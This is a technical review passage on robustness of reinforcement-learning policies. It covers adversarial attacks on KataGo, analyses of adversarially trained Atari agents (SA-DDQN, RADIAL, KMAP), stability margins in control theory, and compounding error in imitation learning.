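The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, so it hardly responds to a threat that a human player would notice.

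There is also evidence that the network responds too strongly to the ring. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, with the ring complete on one and broken on the other. A few channels in one layer differed sharply. When KataGo's developer trained the program on ring positions, those channels changed in much the same way as they did when the ring was broken. The network may therefore react wrongly to the ring, which keeps it from detecting the threat. One can describe the blunder as too little sensitivity to one feature or too much to another.

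People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

Defences have worked mainly against attacks that already existed. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games, even when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

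Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between improving the attacker and improving the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

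| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Further positions added, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
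| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helps the defender. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the table fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The defences also increased the compute needed for an attack, but none of them stopped a newly trained attacker. The defenders had learned to beat only the particular rings they had encountered, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which human players find no harder to counter than the original.

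Training against a varied population of opponents may work better than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested population methods in two-player games by freezing each policy and training an opponent to exploit it. Policies trained with these methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player version of the game, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every policy. The Go results are from networks older than the very strong one the KataGo project released in April 2026.

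The table below sorts the main cases by sensitivity and worst-case performance. Some policies appear twice, under different shift sets.

| | Good worst case | Poor worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity to the feature | Car that always steers straight, if only its camera images can change | The same car, if the road can bend; CoinRun agent, if the coin can move; certified digit classifier, if the digit itself can change; KataGo's estimate of its chances, if an opponent can threaten a ring |
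| High sensitivity to the feature | Breakout agent that depends on brick colour, in the original game; car that follows its position in the lane, in a cross-wind | The same Breakout agent, if the bricks can change colour; runner that responds to its opponent's body, if the opponent can lie down |

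## Atari experiments that measured both

The cases in that table come from different systems, so they don't show what happens to one kind of robustness when engineers train for the other. Since 2021, Korkmaz has studied this by comparing Atari agents trained in different ways. All of these agents are versions of the deep Q-network (DQN). As Huang and colleagues explain, a DQN estimates Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and playing optimally afterwards, for each available action and takes the action with the highest value. Korkmaz's ordinary agents use DDQN, a standard refinement, and most of the adversarially trained ones use SA-DDQN.

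### What SA-DDQN guarantees

Zhang and colleagues designed SA-DDQN to keep the top-ranked action the same when every pixel may change by up to 1/255, which is one step on a 256-level grey scale. For each state s with top-ranked action a*, they add a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = the larger of −c and the maximum over ŝ and a of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ]

Here ŝ is any permitted altered image, a is any action except a*, and c is a small positive constant. If a* is worth 10 in the worst altered image and the best alternative is worth 9.9, the penalty is −0.1. Training widens a*'s lead until it reaches c, and widening it further doesn't change the loss.

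The bounds that they compute for the penalty can also certify a frame, which means proving that no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action there. Zhang and colleagues report the share of actions that they could certify during play, alongside average scores with and without a gradient-based attack:

| Game | Ordinary agent, normal and attacked | SA-DDQN, normal and attacked | Certified actions |
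|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 and −21 | 21 and 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34 and 0 | 30 and 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 and 56 | 1,235 and 1,232 | 98.4% |

In a fourth game, RoadRunner, only 47.5% of the actions could be certified, yet the attack didn't lower SA-DDQN's score of about 44,700. A missing certificate therefore doesn't mean a harmful perturbation exists.

The certificates cover the agent's actions but not its return. Zhang and colleagues write that a "certified reward" is impossible for most tasks because the environment is too complex. Pong is an exception, since an agent whose every action stays the same must get the same score. The certificates also don't cover changes larger than one grey level. But Zhang and colleagues expected wider benefits, such as robustness to sensor noise, and suggested that a similar penalty could help robots outside the simulator.

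### The smallest harmful perturbations

In the first part of the 2021 study, Korkmaz looked for the smallest perturbation that changes an agent's top-ranked action, using an optimisation method by Carlini and Wagner. Korkmaz kept only perturbations below 1/255 per pixel and compared their spatial frequencies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the screen, such as one side being slightly lighter, and high frequencies are fine patterns that vary from pixel to pixel. If F(u, v) is the strength of the wave with frequencies u and v in the two directions, the energy at frequency f is

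E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|² over all u and v whose maximum is f

The perturbations for SA-DDQN agents had more of their energy at low frequencies than those for ordinary agents. Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

The result also has a weaker explanation. Suppose an ordinary agent changes its action in response to a fine pattern of 0.1 grey levels or a broad one of 0.8. If adversarial training removes only the response to the fine pattern, the smallest harmful perturbation becomes the broad one. The average frequency of the smallest harmful perturbations then falls, although the agent is no more sensitive to broad patterns than before.

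Korkmaz also reports that the method defeats SA-DDQN inside the certified limit. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results for RoadRunner, where they could certify fewer than half of the actions. In Freeway, however, they certified every action in their test games. A correct certificate has no exceptions, so both results can't hold for the same network in the same states. Korkmaz trained separate agents and doesn't report how many of their actions could be certified, so the most likely explanation is that the networks differ.

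This part of the study measures whether an action changes, not how much the change reduces return, although Korkmaz describes it as the worst-case perspective. In this report's terms, both parts of the 2021 study measure the policy's output.

### KMAP and HMAP

The second part of the study measures sensitivity to single pixels. KMAP produces a map with one score per pixel, as follows:

1. Take a frame from a game and find the top-ranked action a*.
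2. Set one pixel to zero and find the action a′ that is now top-ranked.
3. Look up the values of both actions in the unaltered frame, and add Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′) to that pixel's score.
4. Restore the pixel, and repeat for every other pixel and every frame.

For example, suppose three actions have values of 10, 9 and 4. A pixel scores 1 if removing it puts the second action on top, and 6 if removing it puts the third on top. If the first action stays on top, the pixel scores 0, however much the values change. Only pixels that can change the decision on their own therefore have nonzero scores in KMAP.

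HMAP uses the same steps with a different score. It converts the action values into probabilities π, with higher-valued actions more probable, and measures the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after the removal:

H = −Σ π(s, a) log π(s′, a)

where s′ is the frame without the pixel. Cross-entropy equals the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities plus the entropy of the first set. With values of 10, 9 and 4, the probabilities can be 0.730, 0.268 and 0.002, and a pixel that has no effect at all then scores 0.59. Every pixel gets this constant in every frame.

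Korkmaz summarises each map with two measures. The first, sparsity, divides the sum of the scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels share the total equally and the others score zero, the result is √k, so a single sensitive pixel gives 1 and a flat map of 84 by 84 pixels gives 84. Despite the name, a lower number means a sparser map. The second measure is the entropy of the scores after a softmax converts them into shares that add up to 1. It is close to 0 if one pixel dominates and ln(84²) = 8.86 if the map is flat.

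| KMAP | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, SA-DDQN | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 8.83 | 0.08 |
| BankHeist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 0.006 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 2.0 | 8.86 | 8.57 |

Adversarial training makes the sensitivity map sparser in all four games. The square of the sparsity figure is the number of equally sensitive pixels that would give the same sparsity. That number drops from about 2,890 to 420 in Freeway and from about 2,480 to 4 in Pong.

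The entropies also fall in every game, but their sizes are hard to trust because they disagree with the sparsity measure. An entropy of h corresponds to e^h equally sensitive pixels. For the SA-DDQN agent in Pong, the entropy gives about 5,250 pixels and the sparsity measure gives 4. For the ordinary agent in BankHeist, the entropy gives one pixel and the sparsity measure gives about 1,480.

This happens because a softmax depends on the scale of the scores. Two pixels with scores of 1 and 2 get shares of 27% and 73%, but if the scores are 10 and 20, the second pixel gets 99.995%. KMAP scores grow with the number of frames and with the scale of the action values, so the entropy can change even if the pattern on the map stays the same. The sparsity measure doesn't have this problem because multiplying every score by the same number leaves it unchanged.

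| HMAP | Sparsity, ordinary | Sparsity, SA-DDQN | Entropy, ordinary | Entropy, SA-DDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 84.00 | 83.92 | 8.862 | 0.568 |
| BankHeist | 84.00 | 84.00 | 8.862 | 0.544 |
| RoadRunner | 84.00 | 84.00 | 8.861 | 8.861 |
| Pong | 84.00 | 84.00 | 8.862 | 8.862 |

Nearly all of these figures describe a flat map. The cross-entropy adds the same constant to every pixel's score, and this constant can be far larger than the differences between pixels, which explains the sparsity columns. A softmax is unaffected by such a constant, so the SA-DDQN map for BankHeist can look flat by one measure and concentrated on one or two pixels by the other. The pixel scores in that map typically differ from their average by only about 0.1%. Korkmaz prefers KMAP because it captures changes in decisions, while HMAP captures changes in probabilities that may not affect those decisions.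 Using the KL divergence alone would at least have removed the constant from HMAP.

The heat maps differ from game to game. In Freeway, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lie where the player acts, while the SA-DDQN agent's form a regular grid. Korkmaz suggests that adversarial training separates vulnerability from the features that matter in the game. But in RoadRunner, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lie in a part of the screen the player can't reach. In BankHeist, both agents have a similar sensitive patch. The ordinary agent's patch covers the fuel gauge, which matters because an empty tank costs a life.

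### Are the action values accurate?

A KMAP score depends on the value of a′, an action that the agent would not normally take. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, found that such values are less accurate in SA-DDQN agents. The test forces an agent to take its second-ranked action in a random share of states and measures the performance drop:

drop = (normal score − changed score) / (normal score − minimum score)

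A drop of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the agent gets the lowest possible score. If an agent ranks its actions well, its second-ranked action should usually be nearly as good as its first. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's drop stayed below 0.55 even when Korkmaz made it take its second-ranked action in a large share of states, while the SA-DDQN agent's drop was larger.

Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, added a test with the lowest-ranked action and averaged the drop over all shares of states from 0 to 1:

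| Game | Second-ranked, ordinary | Second-ranked, adversarial | Lowest-ranked, ordinary | Lowest-ranked, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.191 | 0.449 | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | 0.247 | 0.414 | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.311 | 0.241 |

In all three games, the action that the adversarially trained agents rank worst does less harm than the one they rank second-best, so their rankings below the top action are unreliable. However, the test checks the action values only indirectly, because it often forces many deviations in a row, while an action value predicts the result of one deviation followed by the best play.

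This weakens the KMAP comparison. Whether a pixel scores above zero depends only on whether removing it changes the top-ranked action, but the size of the score depends on values that are less reliable in one of the two agents. Some of the extra sparsity after adversarial training could therefore come from distorted values rather than from a change in which pixels matter.

### Directions that work in several games

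In 2022, Korkmaz tested whether a perturbation calculated for one frame also works in other episodes and games. The method calculates the perturbation for a random frame, scales it to a fixed length and adds it to every frame of another episode. Random noise of that length hardly affects the score. Korkmaz reports the results as "impact", which is the same ratio as the performance drop except that the minimum is the agent's score when it always takes the worst action. The figures below come from an elastic-net method, which favours perturbations that change fewer pixels.

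| Game | New perturbation for each frame | One from another episode | One from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.045 |

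The transfer between games is striking but depends on the method. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations from another game had an impact of less than 0.04 in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

In JamesBond, perturbations designed separately for each frame lowered the agent's score by only about 10%, while a fixed perturbation from another episode lowered it by 61%. The separate perturbations push the agent towards different wrong actions, but the fixed one keeps pushing it towards the same action, which stops it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. A method that looks for the easiest way to change each action can therefore miss the changes that lower the return most.

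Korkmaz then added perturbations from ordinary agents to the images that SA-DDQN agents received. Perturbations from the same game had an impact of 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. Those from another game had impacts of 0.546, 0.241 and 0.659, respectively. Random noise had an impact of at most 0.061, so adversarial training had not removed these shared weaknesses.

The certificates could still be correct, because they only cover perturbations that keep the change to each pixel within a limit. Korkmaz limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead, which allows larger changes to a few pixels.

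### Brightness, blur and other natural changes

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* turned to changes that require no knowledge of the agent. There are six kinds:

- brightness and contrast, which multiply every pixel by α and add β
- blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood
- rotation by a few degrees
- shifting the picture by one or two pixels
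- a perspective change that moves the corners of the picture by up to three pixels
- compression artefacts like those in JPEG files

The impact score now uses the game's lowest possible score as its minimum. In Pong, for example, an agent that normally scores 21 and falls to −20.8 has an impact of 41.8/42 = 0.995.

The natural changes hurt ordinary agents about as much as optimised perturbations did, and sometimes more. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees had an impact of 0.997, compared with 0.982 for Carlini and Wagner's perturbations. Moving the JamesBond screen by one pixel had an impact of 0.865, compared with 0.451 for Carlini and Wagner's. These are averages over ten runs, and Korkmaz chose the strength of each change separately for each game, so they show that mild changes can do this much damage but not that they typically do.

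Only some of the changes that Korkmaz describes as imperceptible are hard to see. In Riverraid, the brightness and contrast change multiplies each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracts 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that turns every pixel darker than about 115 black. Korkmaz measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in an image-recognition network. The LPIPS distance was 0.215 for this change and larger, 0.271, for the optimised perturbation. LPIPS may therefore be a poor guide to what people notice on an Atari screen.

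The most disputed claim in the 2023 study is that ordinary training produces more robust policies than adversarial training. Korkmaz compared ordinary and SA-DDQN agents with agents trained by RADIAL, a later method. RADIAL calculates the highest and lowest value that each action could have under any permitted perturbation. It penalises overlap between the range for the best action and the range for another, and the penalty is larger if the other action is much worse. The impact scores were:

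| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | BankHeist: SA-DDQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
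| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These figures don't support the claim. All but one of the 36 impacts are above 0.8, so almost every agent has collapsed, which leaves little room for differences between them. The exception favours adversarial training, since blur hardly affects the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist. SA-DDQN loses less than the ordinary agent in five of the twelve comparisons, more in four and the same amount in three, and most of the differences are tiny. In Korkmaz's favour, the perturbation strengths were already chosen to defeat ordinary agents, which puts those agents at a disadvantage.

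The better evidence comes from tests that gradually increase the strength of an image change. Korkmaz varied brightness, contrast, rotation and compression this way, and reports that ordinary agents did better than adversarially trained ones over a wide range of strengths. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the adversarially trained agent's performance collapse, with an impact close to 1, but hardly affected the ordinary agent's.

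If the scale runs from 0 to 255, this result fits what SA-DDQN trains for. Adding 1 to every pixel would be inside its permitted set, while adding 3.1 would be about three times the limit. The protection would then end soon after the certified range, and beyond that the agent does worse than an unprotected one. A brightness shift changes the whole screen equally, so it has the lowest possible spatial frequency, and the collapse is consistent with the 2021 finding about low frequencies. Blur removes fine detail, which could be why SA-DDQN handles it so well in BankHeist, but RADIAL gets no such benefit there.

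The sweeps are good evidence that training against tiny perturbations can make an agent less robust to some natural changes, but they don't show that it does so in general.

### Tracking unstable directions

The 2024 study by Korkmaz offers a way to see where an agent is unstable and how this changes. For each frame, the method calculates the gradient g, the direction in which a small change most quickly draws the agent away from its preferred action. It then averages the matrices ggᵀ over all n frames in a set S:

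L(S) = (1/n) Σ ggᵀ

The eigenvector of L(S) with the largest eigenvalue, written G, is the direction that best matches the gradients of all the frames. G has one entry per pixel, so Korkmaz can display it as an image.

To compare two sets of frames, Korkmaz takes the direction G′ from a second set S′ and calculates how much of the instability in the first set it captures:

Λ(S′, S) = G′ᵀL(S)G′ / GᵀL(S)G

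The result lies between 0 and 1. For example, suppose 90% of the instability in S lies along one axis and 10% along another. Λ is 1 if G′ points along the first axis, 0.56 if it points halfway between them, and 0.11 if it points along the second.

| Change to the second run | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
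| Compression | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Rotation | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Perspective | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Blur | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Carlini and Wagner's perturbations | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The first row is the baseline for the others, because even two unaltered games of Pong have a quotient of only 0.49. The perspective change therefore makes little difference in Pong, but in Freeway it lowers the quotient from 0.99 to 0.30. Most of the natural changes move the unstable direction a long way, so sensitivities measured under normal conditions may no longer hold once the picture is rotated or blurred. But the quotient doesn't measure lost performance, because the unstable direction can move without lowering an agent's return, and the agent can fail even if the direction stays the same.

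In SA-DDQN agents, the unstable directions are concentrated on small, separate groups of pixels, in different places than in ordinary agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, SA-DDQN agents' sensitivity also varies much more from frame to frame. Korkmaz plots standardised gradients, so the plots show how uneven each agent's sensitivity is, not which agent is more sensitive on average. Spikes in sensitivity still matter because the bound on lost return that motivated SA-DDQN depends on the most sensitive state.

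### Later tests and optimal robust Q-learning

Korkmaz is the sole author of all these studies, which use similar agents and overlapping sets of games, so they are less independent than their number suggests. Other researchers have found that SA-DDQN and RADIAL work as designed. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) points out that attacking an agent's observations amounts to replacing its policy, so its attack looks for the replacement policy with the lowest return and then for altered images that make the agent follow it. Agents trained with SA-DDQN or RADIAL were much harder to attack this way than ordinary agents, though their simpler, single-frame input may account for some of the difference.

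Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that robustness to small perturbations need not reduce performance. When an opponent can disguise states, there can be no single policy that is best from every state. They therefore assume, roughly, that a permitted perturbation never makes one state look like another where a different action is best. Under this consistency assumption, they prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal against the strongest opponent.

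Their equation for the action values is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ min over ŝ′ of Q(s′, the top-ranked action in ŝ′) ]

Here s′ is the true next state and ŝ′ is the altered image the agent sees. If no permitted image changes the best action, the minimum has no effect and the equation matches the ordinary one.

Ordinary agents are fragile because their training reduces the average error in the action values, so a large error on a rare, slightly altered image counts for little. *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* describes how Li and colleagues change the training loss to reduce the largest error instead, weighted by how often the agent meets each situation and including errors on altered images.

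In 2026, Korkmaz ran the second-ranked and lowest-ranked action tests on agents trained with this method and, in the supplement, on agents trained with RADIAL. Both kinds of agent lost more performance than ordinary agents when forced to take their second-ranked action, and less when forced to take their lowest-ranked one.

Korkmaz also gives a theoretical reason why a penalty like SA-DDQN's could distort the values. Suppose that three actions have true values of 1, 0.30 and 0.28 in some state. Changing the estimates to 1.05, 0.285 and 0.294 increases the best action's lead from 0.70 to 0.756, which lowers the penalty by more than the errors add to the rest of the loss. The third estimate rises because the same parameters determine the values in another state, where the third action is best. Training then leads to estimates that overestimate the best action and reverse the order of the other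 two.

But the proof leaves out the limit −c in the penalty that Zhang and colleagues published. If c is well below 0.7, both sets of estimates have a large enough lead to get the same penalty, so the penalty does not push training toward the wrong ones. The argument could still apply where the true values are closer together than c.

The theorem of Li and colleagues and Korkmaz's tests can both be right. The theorem is about the return of a policy that always takes its highest-ranked action, and such a policy can play perfectly however it ranks the remaining actions. That ranking matters when something stops the agent from taking its first choice, or when a researcher uses the action values to measure sensitivity, as in KMAP.

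## What feedback does to both notions

KMAP and SA-DDQN's certificates treat each game frame separately, but an agent's action also helps determine the next frame. Engineers call this a closed loop. It can make an error grow or shrink it, as with the knocked camera, where the car's drift brought the steering back to zero about a metre off centre. Because a policy's actions affect which states it reaches next, the policy also creates part of its own distribution shift, so two policies in the same car on the same road will receive different images.

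### A policy with one adjustable number

Suppose x is a system's deviation from its target, and each step changes it to

x′ = 1.2x + bu

Here u is the policy's action and b is the strength of the actuator, the motor or other device that carries out the action. Normally b is 1. Without control, the deviation grows by 20% per step, so 1 centimetre becomes 6 after ten steps and 95 after 25. The policy is u = −k × (observed x). Its sensitivity to its only feature, the observed x, is k, which engineers call the gain.

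If the observation is exact, x′ = (1.2 − bk)x. The deviation shrinks only if 1.2 − bk is between −1 and 1, so bk must be between 0.2 and 2.2. If bk is below 0.2, the correction is too weak to stop the growth, and if it is above 2.2, each correction overshoots and leaves a larger deviation on the other side.

Dividing these limits by k gives the range of actuator strengths b for which the loop is stable, which is 0.17 to 1.83 for k = 1.2 and 0.29 to 3.14 for k = 0.7. The more sensitive policy therefore keeps the loop stable if the actuator falls to a fifth of its normal strength but not if its strength doubles, and the reverse is true of the less sensitive policy. The upper limit is always 11 times the lower one, so changing k moves the range without making it wider in relative terms.

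Now suppose that b is 1 but each observation is wrong by up to e. An error changes the action by up to ke, and the state keeps a fraction of that change at every later step. With a = 1.2 − k, the effects of all past errors add up to at most

ke (1 + |a| + |a|² + …) = ke / (1 − |a|)

For k = 0.3, this is 0.3e × 10 = 3e. The other gains give 0.7e × 2 = 1.4e, 1.2e × 1 = 1.2e, and 2e × 5 = 10e.

| Gain k | Actuator strengths survived | Lasting deviation, constant error e | Lasting deviation, worst errors up to e | Observation one step late |
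|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 to 7.33 | 3e | 3e | Stable |
| 0.7 | 0.29 to 3.14 | 1.4e | 1.4e | Stable |
| 1.2 | 0.17 to 1.83 | 1.2e | 1.2e | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.10 to 1.10 | 1.1e | 10e | Unstable |

Raising the sensitivity from 0.3 to 1.2 reduces the worst-case deviation, and raising it further to 2 makes the deviation more than eight times as large. The bound of Zhang and colleagues can't show this, because it multiplies sensitivity by the same constant for every policy. In this loop the multiplier, 1/(1 − |a|), depends on k.

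The ranking also depends on how the errors vary over time. The natural shift, a knocked camera, causes a constant error, and the most sensitive policy (k = 2) does best of the four. An opponent who can choose a new error at every step, as in the Atari studies, harms this policy most by alternating between +e and −e, so that each new error adds to the overshoot from the last. Under these observation perturbations, it does worst of the four.

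Shifts can also combine. If the actuator strength rises to 1.7, the worst lasting deviation is about 12.8e for k = 1.2 and 1.2e for k = 0.7. If the strength drops to 0.3, it is about 2.3e for k = 1.2 and 21e for k = 0.7. Neither gain is more robust to every shift, so choosing between them requires knowing whether the actuator is more likely to strengthen or weaken.

### Stability margins

Control engineers studied both kinds of robustness long before deep learning. Fradkov and Polyak (2020), in *Adaptive and Robust Control in the USSR*, describe a sensitivity theory, developed from the 1960s, of how a system behaves when its parameters change slightly. Robustness theory concerns properties that hold for every admissible change, including large ones. In the example, the derivative of the factor 1.2 − bk with respect to b is −k. By that measure, the policy with k = 1.2 is more sensitive to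 actuator strength than the one with k = 0.7, yet it stays stable with a weaker actuator than the other policy does. The derivative measures how quickly the factor changes with b, but not how far the factor is from the point where the loop becomes unstable.

Some engineers hoped to eliminate sensitivity. In 1939, Schipanov proposed controllers whose output would not depend on outside disturbances, and declared all others unfit. The Soviet Academy of Sciences passed a resolution disapproving of the paper. According to Fradkov and Polyak, later analysis found that complete independence is possible only in special cases, though design tools from this work can reduce the dependence.

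Kharitonov's theorem of 1978 was an early result on large changes. The stability of a linear system depends on the roots of a polynomial, whose coefficients are uncertain when the system is uncertain. Kharitonov proved that if each coefficient can lie anywhere in its own interval, testing four particular polynomials is enough to determine whether all the possible polynomials are stable. The theorem doesn't extend to systems that move in discrete steps, like the example above.

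A stability margin is the usual measure of how much change a loop can tolerate. *Robust Control Past Successes and Future Directions* describes margins as safety factors and defines them as the largest changes in gain or phase the loop can undergo before becoming unstable. A change in gain multiplies the strength of the response, as b does. A change in phase, commonly caused by a delay, shifts the timing of the response to a regular oscillation.

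Testing the two changes separately can be misleading. With k = 0.7, the loop stays stable with an actuator up to 3.14 times as strong as normal, or with observations that arrive one step late. But when observations are late, bk must stay below 1, so the actuator can be at most 1.43 times as strong as normal. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020) presents a margin that lets gain and phase change together, as they do in any real feedback loop.

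Margins became a central concern after a crisis in optimal control. The standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, finds the controller with the lowest average squared cost for a linear system with normally distributed noise. The controller uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, then acts on the estimate. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, recall that an LQG controller designed for a Trident submarine made it surface unexpectedly in a simulation of moderately rough seas.

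A policy can perform well on average and still have a small margin, as the one-number policy shows. If sensor errors are random and independent, the gain with the lowest average squared deviation is about 0.37. With that gain, the loop fails once the actuator drops below 55% of its normal strength, while with k = 1.2 it keeps working down to 17%.

If a controller acts continuously and can measure every state exactly, the optimal design is guaranteed to tolerate a halving of the gain, any increase in gain, or a phase change of up to 60 degrees, even when the change occurs in all control channels at once. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no similar guarantee holds once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

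Doyle's proof is a counterexample with two states, only one of which the controller measures. Let q be the weight on deviations relative to the cost of control, and let σ be the strength of the random disturbances. The optimal gains are then

f = 2 + √(4 + q) for the controller and d = 2 + √(4 + σ) for the filter

If the actuator is m times as strong as the filter assumes, the loop can be stable only if

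1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df)

The controller is optimal for the system it was designed for, but because f and d are both greater than 4, an actuator that is 6.25% too strong always makes this system unstable. With q and σ at 10,000, an excess of 0.01% is enough. Engineers often chose large values of q and σ because they thought this improved sensitivity, but here large values shrink the margins.

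This matters for reinforcement learning because training in a simulator also rewards the best average return. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) works through a discrete-time version of Doyle's example, in which the optimal controller stays stable only for actuator strengths between 0.9802 and 1.0007. A learning algorithm that fully solved this task would find an equally fragile controller. Engineers can restore some of the margin in LQG designs, for instance with loop transfer recovery, but such methods need a model of the system. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) instead estimates gain and delay margins from hardware data, and treats robustness and performance as separate objectives.

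### Compounding error in imitation

Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated images because small errors can take an imitator into states that the expert rarely visited. The imitator may then make larger errors and drift further, which researchers call compounding error.

With a limited set of actions, such as the moves in a board game, the damage is usually modest. Suppose the imitator differs from the expert with probability ε at each of H steps, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. One wrong action can then add at most H to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most εH². For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, this bound is 10, compared with a maximum total loss of 100.

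The argument breaks down for continuous actions such as steering angles and motor forces. An imitator that steers 2.001 degrees where the expert steers 2 has chosen a different action, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the imitator's actual error can grow exponentially, even in systems that settle down with or without the expert in control and when the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. For any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from demonstrations alone, some system in their family makes the error in use grow at least in proportion to 1.05^H, which is a factor of about 130 over 100 steps.

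The proof rests on pairs of systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one such pair, with states x₁ and x₂ and actions u₁ and u₂, the systems are

System A: x₁′ = 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ and x₂′ = −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

System B: x₁′ = −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁ and x₂′ = 0.2x₂ + u₂

In both systems, the expert's u₁ includes −0.6x₂, which cancels the effect of x₂ on x₁. The expert also responds to x₁, with −1.4x₁ in system A and +0.9x₁ in system B. But x₁ is always zero in these demonstrations, so the imitator can't learn from them which response is right.

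Suppose the imitator copies the −0.6x₂ term and guesses cx₁ as the response to x₁. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.4 + c in system A and by −0.9 + c in system B. The best compromise is c = −0.25, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15. Any small error in x₁ therefore grows by 15% per step, or more than a thousandfold in 50 steps. Doing nothing would be safer, since both systems are stable without control. But system A is stable only because of the effect of x₂ on x₁, which the imitator has learned to cancel.

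Neither a test on held-out demonstrations nor a Sobol index computed from them would reveal the fault, because x₁ never varies in that data. Smoothness does not protect a policy either. The error guaranteed by the theorem stops growing at a level proportional to 1/(ML²), where L is the policy's Lipschitz constant and M limits how quickly its slope can change, so the guaranteed error is largest for policies with low sensitivity.

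Simchowitz and colleagues confirmed the effect by simulating a system from their proof. As training continued, an ordinary imitator's error on expert data fell, but its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. Policies that carried out four or eight actions at a time, without using new observations, avoided the exponential growth. This works because the system is stable when left alone. The example with x′ = 1.2x + bu is not, so eight steps without feedback would multiply a deviation by 4.3.

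If the system can be unstable without control, the error can grow like 2^H until it reaches the maximum cost, whatever kind of policy the method learns from the demonstrations.

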